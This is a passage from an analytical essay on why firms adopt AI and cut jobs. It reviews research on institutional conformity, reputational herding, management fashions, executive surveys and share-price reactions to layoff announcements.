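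Mimetic pressure overlaps with learning from others because uncertainty drives both. But an insurer that copies to gain legitimacy can benefit from an automated system even if the system fails a reliable trial, as long as regulators, customers or lenders still expect the insurer to have one.

### Adopting without changing the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how a practice could spread without helping production. They argued that certain professions, programs and technologies, including data processing, become so widely accepted as the rational way to do things that an organization without them looks negligent. Expensive equipment, they added, can bring a hospital or a business prestige even if it is only an excessive cost to its immediate work. A company may hire economists whose forecasts nobody reads, because the forecasts reassure investors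 and, if the plan fails, help managers show that they acted prudently.

Practices that firms adopt to gain legitimacy often get in the way of the work. A firm that refused them would lose support, one that admitted they don't fit would look badly run, and one that promised to reform would concede that its present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations more often settle on decoupling, which means announcing or formally adopting a practice without changing the work. An insurer could announce an AI claims system and appoint a head of AI while its claims handlers went on deciding claims as before.

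To keep this up, managers have to avoid examining results too closely. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees often accept credentials and stated goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, because people who believe in an organization work informally to make things run. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall.

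Decoupling would produce light use of AI. The median adopter in Ramp's data spent $12 per employee a month, and could be a firm that bought a few subscriptions so that it could say it used AI, or equally one starting a careful trial. Spending figures can't distinguish the two, but firms' records might. A firm testing a system has to compare its results with those of staff, a comparison that a decoupled firm has a reason to avoid. Decoupling should also last, while a trial should lead to wider use or cancellation within a year or two.

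Meyer and Rowan expected legitimacy to matter most where output is hard to judge. Their scale runs from producers whose customers can inspect what they buy, where success depends on efficiency, to organizations such as schools and government offices. Carmakers are closer to the first end because customers and governments can examine each car. By this reasoning, a factory can still buy a welding robot to impress visitors, but faulty welds will be noticed quickly. An AI assistant that drafts internal reports badly may stay in use for years because of its reputation.

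### Early and late adopters

If some firms adopt a technology because they need it and others because people expect them to, the reasons for adoption should change over time. Early adopters gain no reputation from an unfamiliar practice, so they should be the organizations with the most pressing problems. Once the practice becomes a mark of good management, organizations without those problems should adopt it too. Researchers can test this by checking whether measures of need predict adoption early on but not later.

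The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker ran the original test in 1983, tracing the spread of civil service reform among American cities from 1880 to 1935. The reform replaced political appointments with hiring by set procedures. Where a state required it, cities adopted it quickly whatever their circumstances, as expected under coercive pressure. Elsewhere it spread gradually. Before 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were dealing with particular administrative problems. Among later adopters those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that these cities adopted the reform because it had become the proper way to run a city.

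*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined a survey with archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study what they gained from total quality management, a program of continual checking and improvement that had become popular in manufacturing. Early adopters tailored the program to their own hospital and gained efficiency, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy.

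Costs and returns alone can produce much of this pattern. Take the claims software described earlier, which saves $4,000 a year per claims handler for five years. At a price of $10 million, it pays only for insurers with more than about 660 handlers, so size predicts very well who buys. If the price falls to $500,000, it pays for any insurer with more than 33. Nearly every remaining insurer should then buy it, and the order in which they do so may depend on when a contract expires or how busy the technology department is. Size would stop predicting adoption even though every purchase was profitable. Someone applying Tolbert and Zucker's test to these insurers would infer that they were seeking legitimacy.

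Late adopters should gain less even when nobody cares about legitimacy, because firms with less to gain have reason to buy later. An insurer with 1,000 handlers that bought at $10 million gains about $5.2 million over the five years, while one with 40 handlers that waited for the lower price gains about $106,000, and both made the right decision. The hospitals' choice of a standard program can also be explained without legitimacy. By the time the late adopters bought, others had found the faults, and a standard version may have been cheaper to install than a tailored one.

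Cost savings cannot explain why a firm would adopt automation at a loss, or why outsiders would reward adoption regardless of results. The hospital study comes closer to showing such a reward than the study of cities does, because it measured legitimacy as well as efficiency. With AI, falling prices could also weaken the link between a firm's need for the technology and its decision to adopt it. In Ramp's data, AI models became much cheaper in 2026, so a weaker link that year would be poor evidence of conformity.

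### Job cuts in the United States and Japan

Job cuts are harder to decouple from practice than a software purchase, because the people are gone, but social pressure may still influence which companies make them and when. McKinley, Sanchez and Schick asked in *Organizational downsizing* why American corporations were so eager to cut staff when the effect on profits was so uncertain. They named three social forces, "constraining, cloning, learning", which roughly match DiMaggio and Powell's coercive, mimetic and normative pressures.

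In 1997 the sociologist Art Budros tested whether such forces mattered among large American firms, using press reports of downsizing programs from 1979 to 1994. He found that larger firms were more likely to downsize, and argued that they are more visible and so attract more criticism from shareholders if they do not cut jobs. Over time, firms appeared increasingly to cut jobs to please shareholders and look up to date, whether or not they needed to, until the business press began to complain of "corporate anorexia". *Short-term pain for long-term gain?* (2024), a meta-analysis, describes the same two-stage pattern, in which downsizing was a response to decline in the 1980s and became a convention in the 1990s.

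In Japan, by contrast, visibility at first discouraged firms from cutting jobs. Large companies had an unwritten agreement to employ their regular staff from graduation until retirement at about 55. When growth stopped after 1991, many managers thought they had too many staff, but cutting jobs would break the agreement. For *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001) interviewed managers and officials who feared that a firm that cut jobs would lose customers and good recruits, and that investors would see the cuts as a sign of desperation. In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. The press treated this as the beginning of the end for lifetime jobs, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements drew no comment.

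Ahmadjian and Robinson followed 1,638 listed companies in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997. They counted a company as downsizing if its workforce fell by at least 5% in a year. They used actual headcounts because newspapers mostly reported planned cuts. The share of companies that downsized rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997. By then, more than half had downsized at least once.

Companies with low profits or weak sales growth were more likely to cut staff. Among companies with similar performance, those that were large or old, paid high wages, or had ranked among graduates' favorite employers in the 1980s were more reluctant to do so. This reluctance faded as more companies across the economy cut staff. Ahmadjian and Robinson call the effect "safety in numbers" because critics are less likely to single out any one firm when many do something the public dislikes.

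Well-known firms would cut jobs last because bad publicity would cost them more. Suppose that cutting jobs would save a well-known company ¥400 million, and that bad publicity would cost it ¥600 million if no other company had cut, with this cost falling in proportion to the share of other companies that have. The company will wait until a third of the others have cut. An obscure company with the same savings and a publicity cost of ¥300 million will cut immediately, which lowers the well-known company's publicity cost.

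The example doesn't require anyone to admire job cuts, and in this respect Ahmadjian and Robinson differ from the usual theory. If job cuts had become a sign of good management in Japan, healthy companies would have begun making them too, and the link between poor performance and cuts would have weakened. Ahmadjian and Robinson looked for this change and didn't find it. Up to 1997, Japanese companies that cut staff were still mostly those with poor profits and sales growth. They had financial reasons to cut jobs, but waited until enough other companies were doing it to shield them from criticism.

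An outsider can learn more from a wave of cuts when firms are seeking safety in numbers than when they are in an information cascade, where the thousandth firm's choice reveals nothing about its own evidence. Firms seeking safety in numbers still act on their own circumstances, so the wave partly reveals problems they had been hiding. For example, a company that automated its call center only after ten others had done so might have known for years that the system worked.

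The Japanese evidence is limited because something else may have changed over the same years, such as public attitudes or the general mood among managers. Ahmadjian and Robinson controlled for economic growth, a steady trend over time, and the possibility that large companies had more money to survive on. Large companies did endure more years of losses before cutting, but accounting for this did not remove their response to other companies' cuts. For workforce reductions of 10% or more, the safety-in-numbers effect was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Ahmadjian and Robinson attributed this to the rarity of such large cuts, which would have stood out even in 1997.

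Companies with more foreign shareholders were more likely to cut jobs, presumably because American and European investors cared less about lifetime employment. These companies also became more likely to cut jobs as cuts spread, although they should have needed safety in numbers least. Ahmadjian and Robinson infer that even these companies wanted less publicity. Foreign investors may also have pressed harder once they could point to cuts at other Japanese companies, or managers may have learned from earlier cuts how to carry them out.

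Business schools can spread a different idea of good management, as foreign investors did in Japan. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire (2022), examines firms that appointed a manager with a business degree. Within five years, wages were about 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been, while output, investment and employment grew no faster. When rising exports increased profits, managers without business degrees shared the gain with workers, but those with business degrees did not. Danish data on why students chose their degrees suggest that this difference came from the education itself, and not just from the kind of person who seeks it.

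This is good evidence that shared training changes how managers treat workers, as normative pressure predicts, but it does not show that firms gained legitimacy. Paying less for the same output leaves more for the owners, who may have appointed business-trained managers for that reason. The study also concerns pay, so it does not show whether these managers automate more readily than others in the same position.

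### How strong the pressures are

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein argued in 1999 that researchers testing DiMaggio and Powell's theory had concentrated on mimetic pressure and had read imitation into results that coercion or professional norms could explain just as well. Suppose a large retailer adopts warehouse robots and most of its suppliers do too within two years. The suppliers may have imitated a prominent firm, but the retailer may instead have demanded faster deliveries than they could manage without robots, or all of the firms may have hired logistics managers from the same few university programs. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need the supply contracts and the managers' backgrounds as well as the adoption dates.

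Heugens and Lander tried to measure the pressures with a meta-analysis. In their 2007 working paper, they found strong support for mimetic pressure and mixed support for the other two. However, they counted all three of Haunschild and Miner's patterns as mimetic pressure, and a firm that copies what has worked for others may only be trying to learn. The finding therefore supports imitation in general but doesn't show whether firms imitate to gain legitimacy or for other reasons.

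The published version, Lander and Heugens (2009), in *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, is more modest about the theory as a whole, concluding that social structure has only a weak influence on organizations. In 2007 the two researchers had found that conforming improved an organization's reputation and public endorsement but not its substantive performance. In 2009 they found that it improved substantive performance as well. Because this result changed between versions of the same project, it probably depends heavily on which studies they pooled and how they adjusted them. It is therefore weak evidence that conforming improves performance.

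Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because the working paper's examples of substantive benefits included lower compliance costs and a higher stock market valuation, both of which can come from outsiders' approval. A regulator may inspect firms less often if it trusts the standard system they use, and investors may pay more for a firm that looks modern, even if its production costs have not fallen. Successful organizations can also afford fashionable practices more easily than struggling ones, which would make conformity seem to cause profits that came before it.

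Pressure that is weak on average can still be strong in particular places, and Lander and Heugens found that its strength varied with features of the field. In 1977, Meyer and Rowan proposed measuring it more directly by asking how much banks would lend to firms that differed only in whether they followed an accepted practice, such as attaching econometric projections to their plans. A researcher could do the same with AI by sending loan officers two versions of an insurer's business plan, only one of which mentions an AI claims system. Both versions would have to contain the same forecasts of costs and claims and state that independent auditors had checked them. Otherwise, a loan officer who offered the AI insurer more might do so because they expected it to have lower costs.

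## What managers gain by following a fashion

Some rewards for imitation go to the whole firm, as when a lender favors an insurer because it has an AI system, but others go only to the firm's managers. A manager's pay and job depend on whether other people think she is able, which they must judge from a few decisions whose results depend partly on luck. She may therefore prefer a choice that is worse for the firm but safer for her reputation.

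### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy other managers and ignore their own useful information. In their model, nobody knows whether a manager is able, including the manager. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each has a private signal about it, and the second also sees what the first decided. The managers care only about how able employers think they are, and employers revise that judgment after everyone learns whether the investment paid off.

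The model's main assumption is that able managers receive similar signals because they observe parts of the same truth, while other managers receive only noise. If events mislead one able manager, they mislead other able managers too. A manager who makes a mistake alone therefore looks less able than one who makes the same mistake as others. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls this sharing the blame.

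Suppose the managers of two insurers consider the $10 million claims system, which is as likely to work as to fail. Half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 90% of the time and anyone else's 50%, and two able managers always receive the same signal. The first manager has a good signal and buys. The second has a bad one. If the labor market assumes that each manager acts on her signal, it will put the chance that the second is able at:

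| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 66% | 33% |
| Opposite to the first manager's | 60% | 7% |

The two signals cancel out, so the second manager thinks the system has a 50% chance of working. Buying gives her an average reputation of about 50%. Declining gives her 33%, because two able managers never disagree, so a disagreement leaves three equally likely possibilities: only the first is able, only the second is, or neither is. So she buys, even though a system with a 50% chance of working loses her insurer $2.4 million on average.

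The labor market would eventually realize that second managers buy regardless of their signals. A second manager's purchase would then reveal nothing about her, and her reputation would stay at 50%. She would still buy, because the market would take a refusal as proof of a bad signal, which would lower her reputation to 33% on average.

Unlike a manager in an information cascade, she expects the purchase to lose money. On the figures in the table, she would buy at any chance of success above 31%, but her insurer would profit only above 66%. A trial would change her decision only if the result were very bad. If nobody found out whether the system worked, the only evidence of her ability would be whether she agreed with the first manager. Her reputation would be 60% if she agreed and 33% if she did not, a wider gap than before. This matters for AI because its results are often hard to see.

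Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would not herd if able managers' signals were independent. The second manager's reputation would then be 64% if she was right and 17% if she was wrong, whatever the first had done, and at a 50% chance of success she would be indifferent between buying and declining. In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this holds only if the odds are exactly even at the start. If 55% of such systems work, the second manager's reputation averages 43% if she buys and 38% if she declines. She therefore buys, and the insurer she works for loses about $1.7 million on average. In the model, her reputation depends only on whether she was right, not on how much she lost, so she buys whenever the chance of success is above one half.

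Real managers also own shares and earn bonuses, which the model leaves out, so they will not ignore losses entirely. Researchers can test for a reputational motive by looking at when managers copy more or less. In the model of *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers herd more when experts' information overlaps. Someone who copied only to learn should copy less then, because the others would know little that she did not. People with a high reputation herd less, because their reputation protects them if the choice turns out badly. The paper's test compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. Researchers could make the same comparison between chief executives who won business awards and those who narrowly missed them.

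### The safety of the industry standard

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, gives a reason for conformity that does not depend on who decides first. Boards compare managers with their peers because some conditions affect a whole industry, as when a bad year for storms raises every insurer's claims. If a manager uses the same technology as everyone else, the comparison accounts for these shared conditions and is accurate. If she uses an unusual one, the board cannot easily separate her skill from the effects of the technology. Zwiebel shows that most managers may therefore turn down an innovation that is better than the industry standard.

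Suppose a board dismisses any claims manager whose measured results fall below a fixed line. One manager expects to finish five points above it. With the usual system, luck gives her results a standard deviation of about three points. A new system would add two points to her expected result, but the standard deviation of her measured results would be eight because the board has nothing similar to compare the system with. Although the new system is better on average, it would raise her risk of dismissal from 5% to 19%.

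A manager who expects to finish five points below the cutoff for keeping her job should want the new system, because it raises her chance of keeping the job from 5% to 35%. A manager who expects to finish 25 points above the cutoff is safe either way and can choose the better system. Managers in the middle stay with the standard system.

A cautious manager avoids unusual choices, but what counts as unusual can change. While most insurers employ people to handle claims, such a manager avoids automating the work. Once most insurers have automated, the same manager may automate too, without having learned anything new about the software.

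### Who decides what is modern

According to Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996), consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press compete to tell managers which choice is the accepted one. Technology vendors, which he does not list, have the same interest. A management fashion is a temporary collective belief, spread by these groups, that a technique is the modern way to manage. Meyer and Rowan had argued that managers have to look efficient where efficiency is hard to measure. Abrahamson adds that they also have to look up to date, because shareholders, employees and customers expect continual improvement. A technique that stayed in fashion too long would no longer look like progress, so new techniques have to keep replacing old ones.

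Abrahamson divides the work of the fashion setters into four stages:

- **Creation.** Managers probably invent most new techniques. Fashion setters also invent some and rediscover forgotten ones.
- **Selection.** Fashion setters pick the techniques that they think managers are about to want, for instance because foreign competition has become tougher.
- **Processing.** They build an argument that a company has a dangerous weakness and that the technique will cure it. The evidence ranges from careful research to a few successful companies that happened to use the technique.
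- **Dissemination.** They spread the argument through articles, books and courses. A study of writing on corporate culture suggested that academic journals took their language from the business press, and not the other way round.

Fashions end partly because well-regarded companies adopt a technique to stand out, then need a new one once less well-regarded companies copy them. Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve quality. Consultants and journalists promoted it in the early 1980s as a secret of Japanese success. He cites an estimate that 90% of the Fortune 500 had adopted quality circles by about 1982, and a survey in which more than 80% of the adopters had abandoned them by 1987. Press coverage rose and fell over nearly the same years, returning to its original level by 1986.

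Companies that tried quality circles in good faith and found them useless would have produced much the same rise and fall. The timing would differ, since a firm that learns from experience drops a technique after its own poor results, while a firm that follows fashion drops it when the press loses interest. In 1991 Abrahamson attributed demand for new techniques to managers' collective tastes, much as with clothes, but by 1996 he argued that real economic problems also create demand. He also objected to treating fashions as trivial, because thousands of people were losing their jobs to the reengineering programs then in vogue.

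### Admired and better paid, but no more profitable

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested who benefits, if anyone, when a company follows a management fashion. They studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies and three techniques popular in the early 1990s: quality programs, work teams and "empowerment", which meant giving employees more say. They used press articles to measure each company's link to these techniques in two ways. Exposure was the number of articles that mentioned the company together with a technique, relative to the company's size. Focus was the share of all articles about the company that mentioned a technique.

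To find out which companies had really changed their work, the researchers used an earlier study in which a former senior examiner for a national quality award had interviewed managers and rejected companies whose quality programs were inadequate. Of the 100 companies, 36 had passed. Passing correlated only moderately with press exposure (0.43, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so press coverage was a rough guide to what companies did.

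Neither press coverage nor a verified quality program predicted any change in profitability over three to five years, and in the one-year comparison, companies that focused more on the techniques had lower profits. But reputation improved, as measured by *Fortune* magazine's survey, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Staw and Epstein found that among companies with the same reputation in 1991 and similar size and profits, those with a verified quality program scored about 0.35 points higher in 1995, on a scale where the average was 6.67. Press coverage raised reputation further, whether or not the company had a verified program.

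The raters gave companies associated with the techniques higher marks for innovation and quality of management, which are hard to check, but not for financial soundness or use of assets, so they do not seem to have been careless.

Chief executives' salary and bonus, which averaged about $2.2 million in 1995, rose more at companies that the press linked to the techniques. Company profitability had no significant effect on this pay. The techniques made no difference to long-term pay such as stock options, which boards usually tie to performance. Press coverage predicted pay even when Staw and Epstein took reputation into account, which suggests that boards were not simply rewarding a better reputation.

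This is close to what the reputational models predict, but an energetic chief executive might attract press coverage and also negotiate a raise, without either causing the other. The result for profits is also imprecise. The estimated effect of a verified quality program was slightly positive, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.55, so the study could have missed a worthwhile gain. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that they might have found benefits if they had looked at product defects or single plants.

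Technology may be different from management techniques, because a company can keep using it after the fashion passes. Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, studied 109 large companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight innovations that were once in fashion, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer management software. When a company's name appeared 1% more often in articles that mentioned a fashionable technology, its reputation score was 0.52% higher the next year and its chief executive's salary and bonus were 0.27% higher. The effect on reputation held even if the company had not invested in the technology.

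Among companies that invested, each $1 million was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive the next year, regardless of how the company performed. It was also associated with a reputation score 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale. The reputation estimate cannot hold for large budgets, because $14 million would then be enough to move a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

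The companies that invested more than their peers had lower profits the next year but higher profits by the third year. Wang suggests that the technology disrupted these companies before it raised their profits. A technology can therefore benefit a firm even if the firm adopted it because it was fashionable.

Managers and firms still have different interests in when to buy. Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained no reputation from it. For the insurer, waiting a year was worth $2.7 million more than buying the $10 million system at once. But if Wang's estimate held for a purchase of that size, the insurer's chief executive would earn about $450,000 more by buying while the system was in fashion. A board that wanted her to wait would have to offset that reward.

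### Chief executives on why they invest in AI

In early 2025, IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". They said that a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. Yet 68% also said that their organization had clear measures of the return on innovation, which fits poorly with investing before the value is clear.

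The consulting firm BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets for its 2026 report, among them 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives believed that their jobs were at stake if AI did not pay off, and 94% said they would keep investing at current or higher levels even without a return in the next year. Their confidence that AI would pay off varied by place:

| Where the chief executives work | Confident that AI will pay off |
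|---|---|
| India and Greater China | about 75% |
| Europe | 61% |
| United States | 52% |
| United Kingdom | 44% |

Western chief executives were also more likely to say that their companies were investing because they felt pressure or wanted to avoid falling behind. An executive who doubts that AI will pay off but invests under pressure is in much the same position as the second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

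Chief executives may risk their jobs more by lagging in AI than by overspending on it. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, an article on the same survey by Apotheker, a BCG partner, reports that more than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of an inadequate AI strategy. A company that wastes money on AI along with all its competitors loses no share to them. But the pressure to keep up has limits, since 60% of the chief executives had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors.

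IBM and BCG sell AI services, so they are fashion setters in Abrahamson's sense, and their reports contain the arguments he described as well as data. IBM's vice chairman wrote in the company's 2025 press release that leaders who were not using AI were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a survey of another 2,000 chief executives, reports 17% higher revenue growth for "AI-first" leaders. To count as AI-first, a chief executive had to agree with five statements, including that the company had a team assessing the effects of quantum computing. Growing companies can more easily afford such a team, so the figure does not show that an AI-first approach raises revenue.

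In the same report, nearly half of chief executives in 2024 expected AI investment to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said that it was. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2024 question was about generative AI and the 2026 question was about AI agents. Despite the shortfall, 72% now expect AI to be mainly driving growth by 2030.

Survey answers reflect what chief executives are willing to say, though an admission of investing before the value is clear deserves some weight because it is unflattering. The answers don't show how much they would have invested without the pressure. "Falling behind" might mean losing customers to a cheaper rival, which is a sound business reason to invest, or looking old-fashioned to the board. The IBM question also covered "some technologies," not only AI. When a consulting firm reports that 94% of chief executives will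 keep spending, each of them learns what the others are doing. In the Italian experiment, news of that sort raised firms' plans to buy robots but not their plans to use AI.

### The "AI-first" memos

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made routine use of AI a basic expectation of staff. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work. Three weeks later Luis von Ahn of the language-learning company Duolingo declared his company "AI-first" and said teams would get new staff only if they could not automate more of their work. The heads of the software company Box and the freelance marketplace Fiverr sent staff similar messages that spring.

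The memos' similar timing and wording suggest imitation, at least in how the executives presented their plans. But the executives had all just watched the same AI models improve, and each might have tightened hiring without the others' example. Staw and Epstein's results suggest that a memo could improve a chief executive's standing even if the work did not change. That benefit is not guaranteed. Many of Duolingo's customers objected to its memo, and von Ahn soon wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what his employees do.

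Fear of dismissal is an unlikely motive in these four cases, because each chief executive had founded or co-founded the company, and founders are usually harder to remove than hired managers. These four may have believed what they wrote, or wanted to be seen leading. The models of managers' careers apply better to hired chief executives who later sent such memos. Hiring records could show whether companies followed the rule, by revealing how often they let a team hire after it had tried AI and failed.

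## How share prices react to layoff announcements

A chief executive who announces that AI will replace staff may hope that investors will push up the share price. This motive is easier to check than most motives for imitation, because share prices are public and respond to news within days. Researchers use event studies, which measure abnormal returns in the days around an announcement. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that general market movement does not explain.

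### How an event study works

Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, applied the method to large American companies. For each layoff announcement, they took the company's daily returns from 60 to 30 trading days beforehand and estimated how closely its shares usually followed the market. This gave them two numbers. The first, a, is the company's usual return on a day when the market does not move. The second, b, is how many percentage points its return changes when the market's return changes by one point. The abnormal return on day t is then

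Rₜ − (a + bMₜ),

where Rₜ is the company's return that day and Mₜ is the market's. Farber and Hallock added up the abnormal returns for three days: the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

Suppose an insurer announces on a Wednesday that it will cut 400 jobs. Its a is zero and its b is 1.2.

| Day | Market's return | Predicted return | Insurer's return | Abnormal return |
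|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | −0.2% |
| Wednesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Thursday | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Total | 0.5% | 0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |

The insurer's shares fell by only 0.9%, but they should have risen by 0.6% with the market, so the abnormal return is −1.5%.

A single company's abnormal return means little, because the three-day returns in Farber and Hallock's data had a standard deviation of about 5%. A company could easily lose 1.5% for reasons unrelated to its layoffs. These unrelated movements tend to cancel out in an average over many announcements. The standard error of the average is about one percentage point with 25 announcements, which is too large to detect most plausible effects, and about 0.13 points with 1,500.

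### What the reaction includes

Even a precise estimate of the average share price reaction combines several effects. Suppose that cutting the 400 jobs saves the insurer $32 million a year for five years. At a 10% discount rate, these savings are worth $121 million today. After $21 million in severance pay, the cut adds $100 million in value, or 2.5% if the insurer is worth $4 billion.

If news of a layoff leaks, the price change on the day of the announcement understates this gain. If rumors had already led investors to consider the cut 60% likely, the share price would already include 1.5 points of the gain, and the announcement would add only the remaining point. Farber and Hallock dated each layoff by its report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and they acknowledge that they miss part of the effect if investors knew earlier. They illustrate the problem with research on the minimum wage.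 President George H. W. Bush's veto of an increase was expected, so share prices would have reacted little that day. Labor Secretary Robert Reich's later suggestion that the administration should not push for an increase was unexpected, which made it more useful to researchers.

Investors can also learn from a layoff announcement that a company is selling less than they thought. If the insurer is cutting jobs because it has lost customers worth $160 million in future profit, and investors learn this from the announcement, the share price falls by 4% for the lost customers and rises by 2.5% for the savings, for a total of −1.5%, as in the table. The cut still helped shareholders, because without it they would have lost the full 4% once the insurer's results revealed the missing customers.

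Some of the reaction may reflect news about the whole industry, as the Cleveland Fed paper on competitors' share prices concluded. Farber and Hallock's formula subtracts only the movement of the whole market, so the abnormal return still includes the effect of industry news. If other insurers' shares also lost 1% relative to the market that week, only half a point of the 1.5% loss would be specific to the insurer that cut jobs. This matters for imitation because, if one insurer's cuts persuade investors that AI can handle claims, its rivals' shares may rise before they cut any jobs.

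### Thirty years of layoffs

Farber and Hallock searched the *Wall Street Journal* for layoffs at every company that had been in the Fortune 500 between 1970 and 1999. They found 4,273 announcements by 702 companies for which they also had share prices. The median announcement covered 700 workers. The most announcements came in 1982, when unemployment was very high, and the fewest in 1997, when it was very low.

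Across all three decades, the average three-day reaction was −0.32%, but it shrank from one decade to the next. The table also separates isolated announcements, those with no dividend or earnings announcement within ten days and no other layoff at the same company in the previous 100 days, from the rest. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

| Period | Announcements | Average reaction | 95% interval | Isolated announcements | Other announcements |
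|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1,529 | −0.59% | −0.82% to −0.37% | −0.91% | −0.43% |
| 1980s | 1,533 | −0.24% | −0.47% to −0.01% | −0.61% | −0.06% |
| 1990s | 1,211 | −0.06% | −0.36% to 0.24% | −0.23% | 0.03% |

In every decade, investors reacted worse to isolated layoffs than to others, possibly because companies released good news at about the same time as the others. Share prices fell by an average of 0.01% when there was a dividend announcement around the same time and 0.58% when there was not. About 47% of the layoffs came within ten days of a dividend announcement. If the timing were random, a company that announces a dividend every three months would have about a quarter of its layoffs fall that close, or a third if the ten days are trading days. Companies may have timed their layoffs to coincide with dividends, or boards may have approved both at the same meeting. Surprise could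 explain some of the remaining difference, since investors learn less from a company's second layoff within 100 days than from its first.

Farber and Hallock considered whether the reaction had weakened because layoffs had come to signal efficiency instead of falling sales. The reasons companies gave did change. A slump in demand accounted for 47% of announcements in the 1970s and 31% in the 1990s, while reorganization rose from 9% to 24%. Investors also reacted worse to layoffs blamed on demand than to any other kind.

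Share prices reacted less negatively to layoff announcements in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and nearly all of the change came from milder reactions to the same stated reasons. If investors had reacted to each reason in the 1990s as they did in the 1970s, the new mix of reasons would have moved the average only from −0.59% to about −0.52%. The average reaction to layoffs that companies blamed on costs, for example, went from −0.87% to 0.29%, although reactions to plant closings got worse. In Farber and Hallock's regression, the gap between the two decades was 0.43 percentage points before allowing for stated reasons and 0.41 points afterward.

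Farber and Hallock also ruled out other explanations for the weaker reaction. Layoff announcements had not become less newsworthy, because individual reactions varied more in the 1990s than in the 1970s. The shift of layoffs away from manufacturing had not caused the change either, since reactions became milder within manufacturing too. Companies outside manufacturing, the nearest comparison for firms that now cut office jobs, had an average reaction close to zero in all three decades. Farber and Hallock could not identify why the reaction had weakened, but they raised the possibility that companies' stated reasons for layoffs may be a poor guide to the true ones.

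### Defensive and offensive cuts

Capelle-Blancard and Couderc, in *How Do Shareholders Respond to Downsizing?*, pooled 41 event studies to see whether a company's situation affects how share prices react to layoffs. The studies covered about 15,000 announcements in 14 countries between 1970 and 2001. The weighted average reaction over three days was about −0.2%. Of 130 estimates, only three were significantly positive, about as many as chance would produce if layoffs had no effect.

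Capelle-Blancard and Couderc distinguished defensive cuts, which companies make because they are in difficulty, from offensive cuts, which healthy companies make as part of a reorganization. Reactions to defensive cuts were about 1.7 percentage points worse. Offensive cuts did not bring a significant gain in any period, so healthy companies mostly avoided a loss. Reactions were also worse when a company set aside money to pay for the layoffs, presumably because investors took this as a sign of high costs. Reactions did not differ by country.

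Part of the gap in share price reactions between the two kinds of layoff may come from how studies classify them. Most studies take the company's motive from press reports, and Capelle-Blancard and Couderc point out that a journalist who has already seen the share price fall may be more likely to describe the layoffs as defensive. Discarding reports written after the market reacted would remove this bias but leave far fewer announcements to study.

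The meta-analysis *Short-term pain for long-term gain?* covers 905 effect sizes from 114 studies, including more recent ones. It expresses each effect as a correlation, r. An r of −0.10 is small, since it means that downsizing accounts for about 1% of the variation in returns. The results differ by decade:

| Decade | Performance before the cuts, compared with firms that did not downsize | Change in the firm's own performance before the cuts | Market reaction at the time |
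|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 1990s | no significant link | no significant link | no significant link |
| 2000s | no significant link | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The pattern suggests that investors react to what a layoff reveals about a company. In the 1980s and 2000s, companies tended to cut jobs after doing badly, so a layoff suggested weak demand. In the 1990s, when downsizing had become accepted, healthy companies cut jobs too, so an announcement revealed less. This may help explain Farber and Hallock's puzzle, because a company's past performance is probably a better guide to its condition than the reason it gives the press.

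Defensive cuts had an r of −0.23 and offensive cuts an r of 0.10, the only significantly positive effect in the meta-analysis. The researchers found a small share-price gain for cuts by healthy companies, where Capelle-Blancard and Couderc had found none. Both results are consistent with a real gain that is too small to distinguish from the ordinary movement of a single share.

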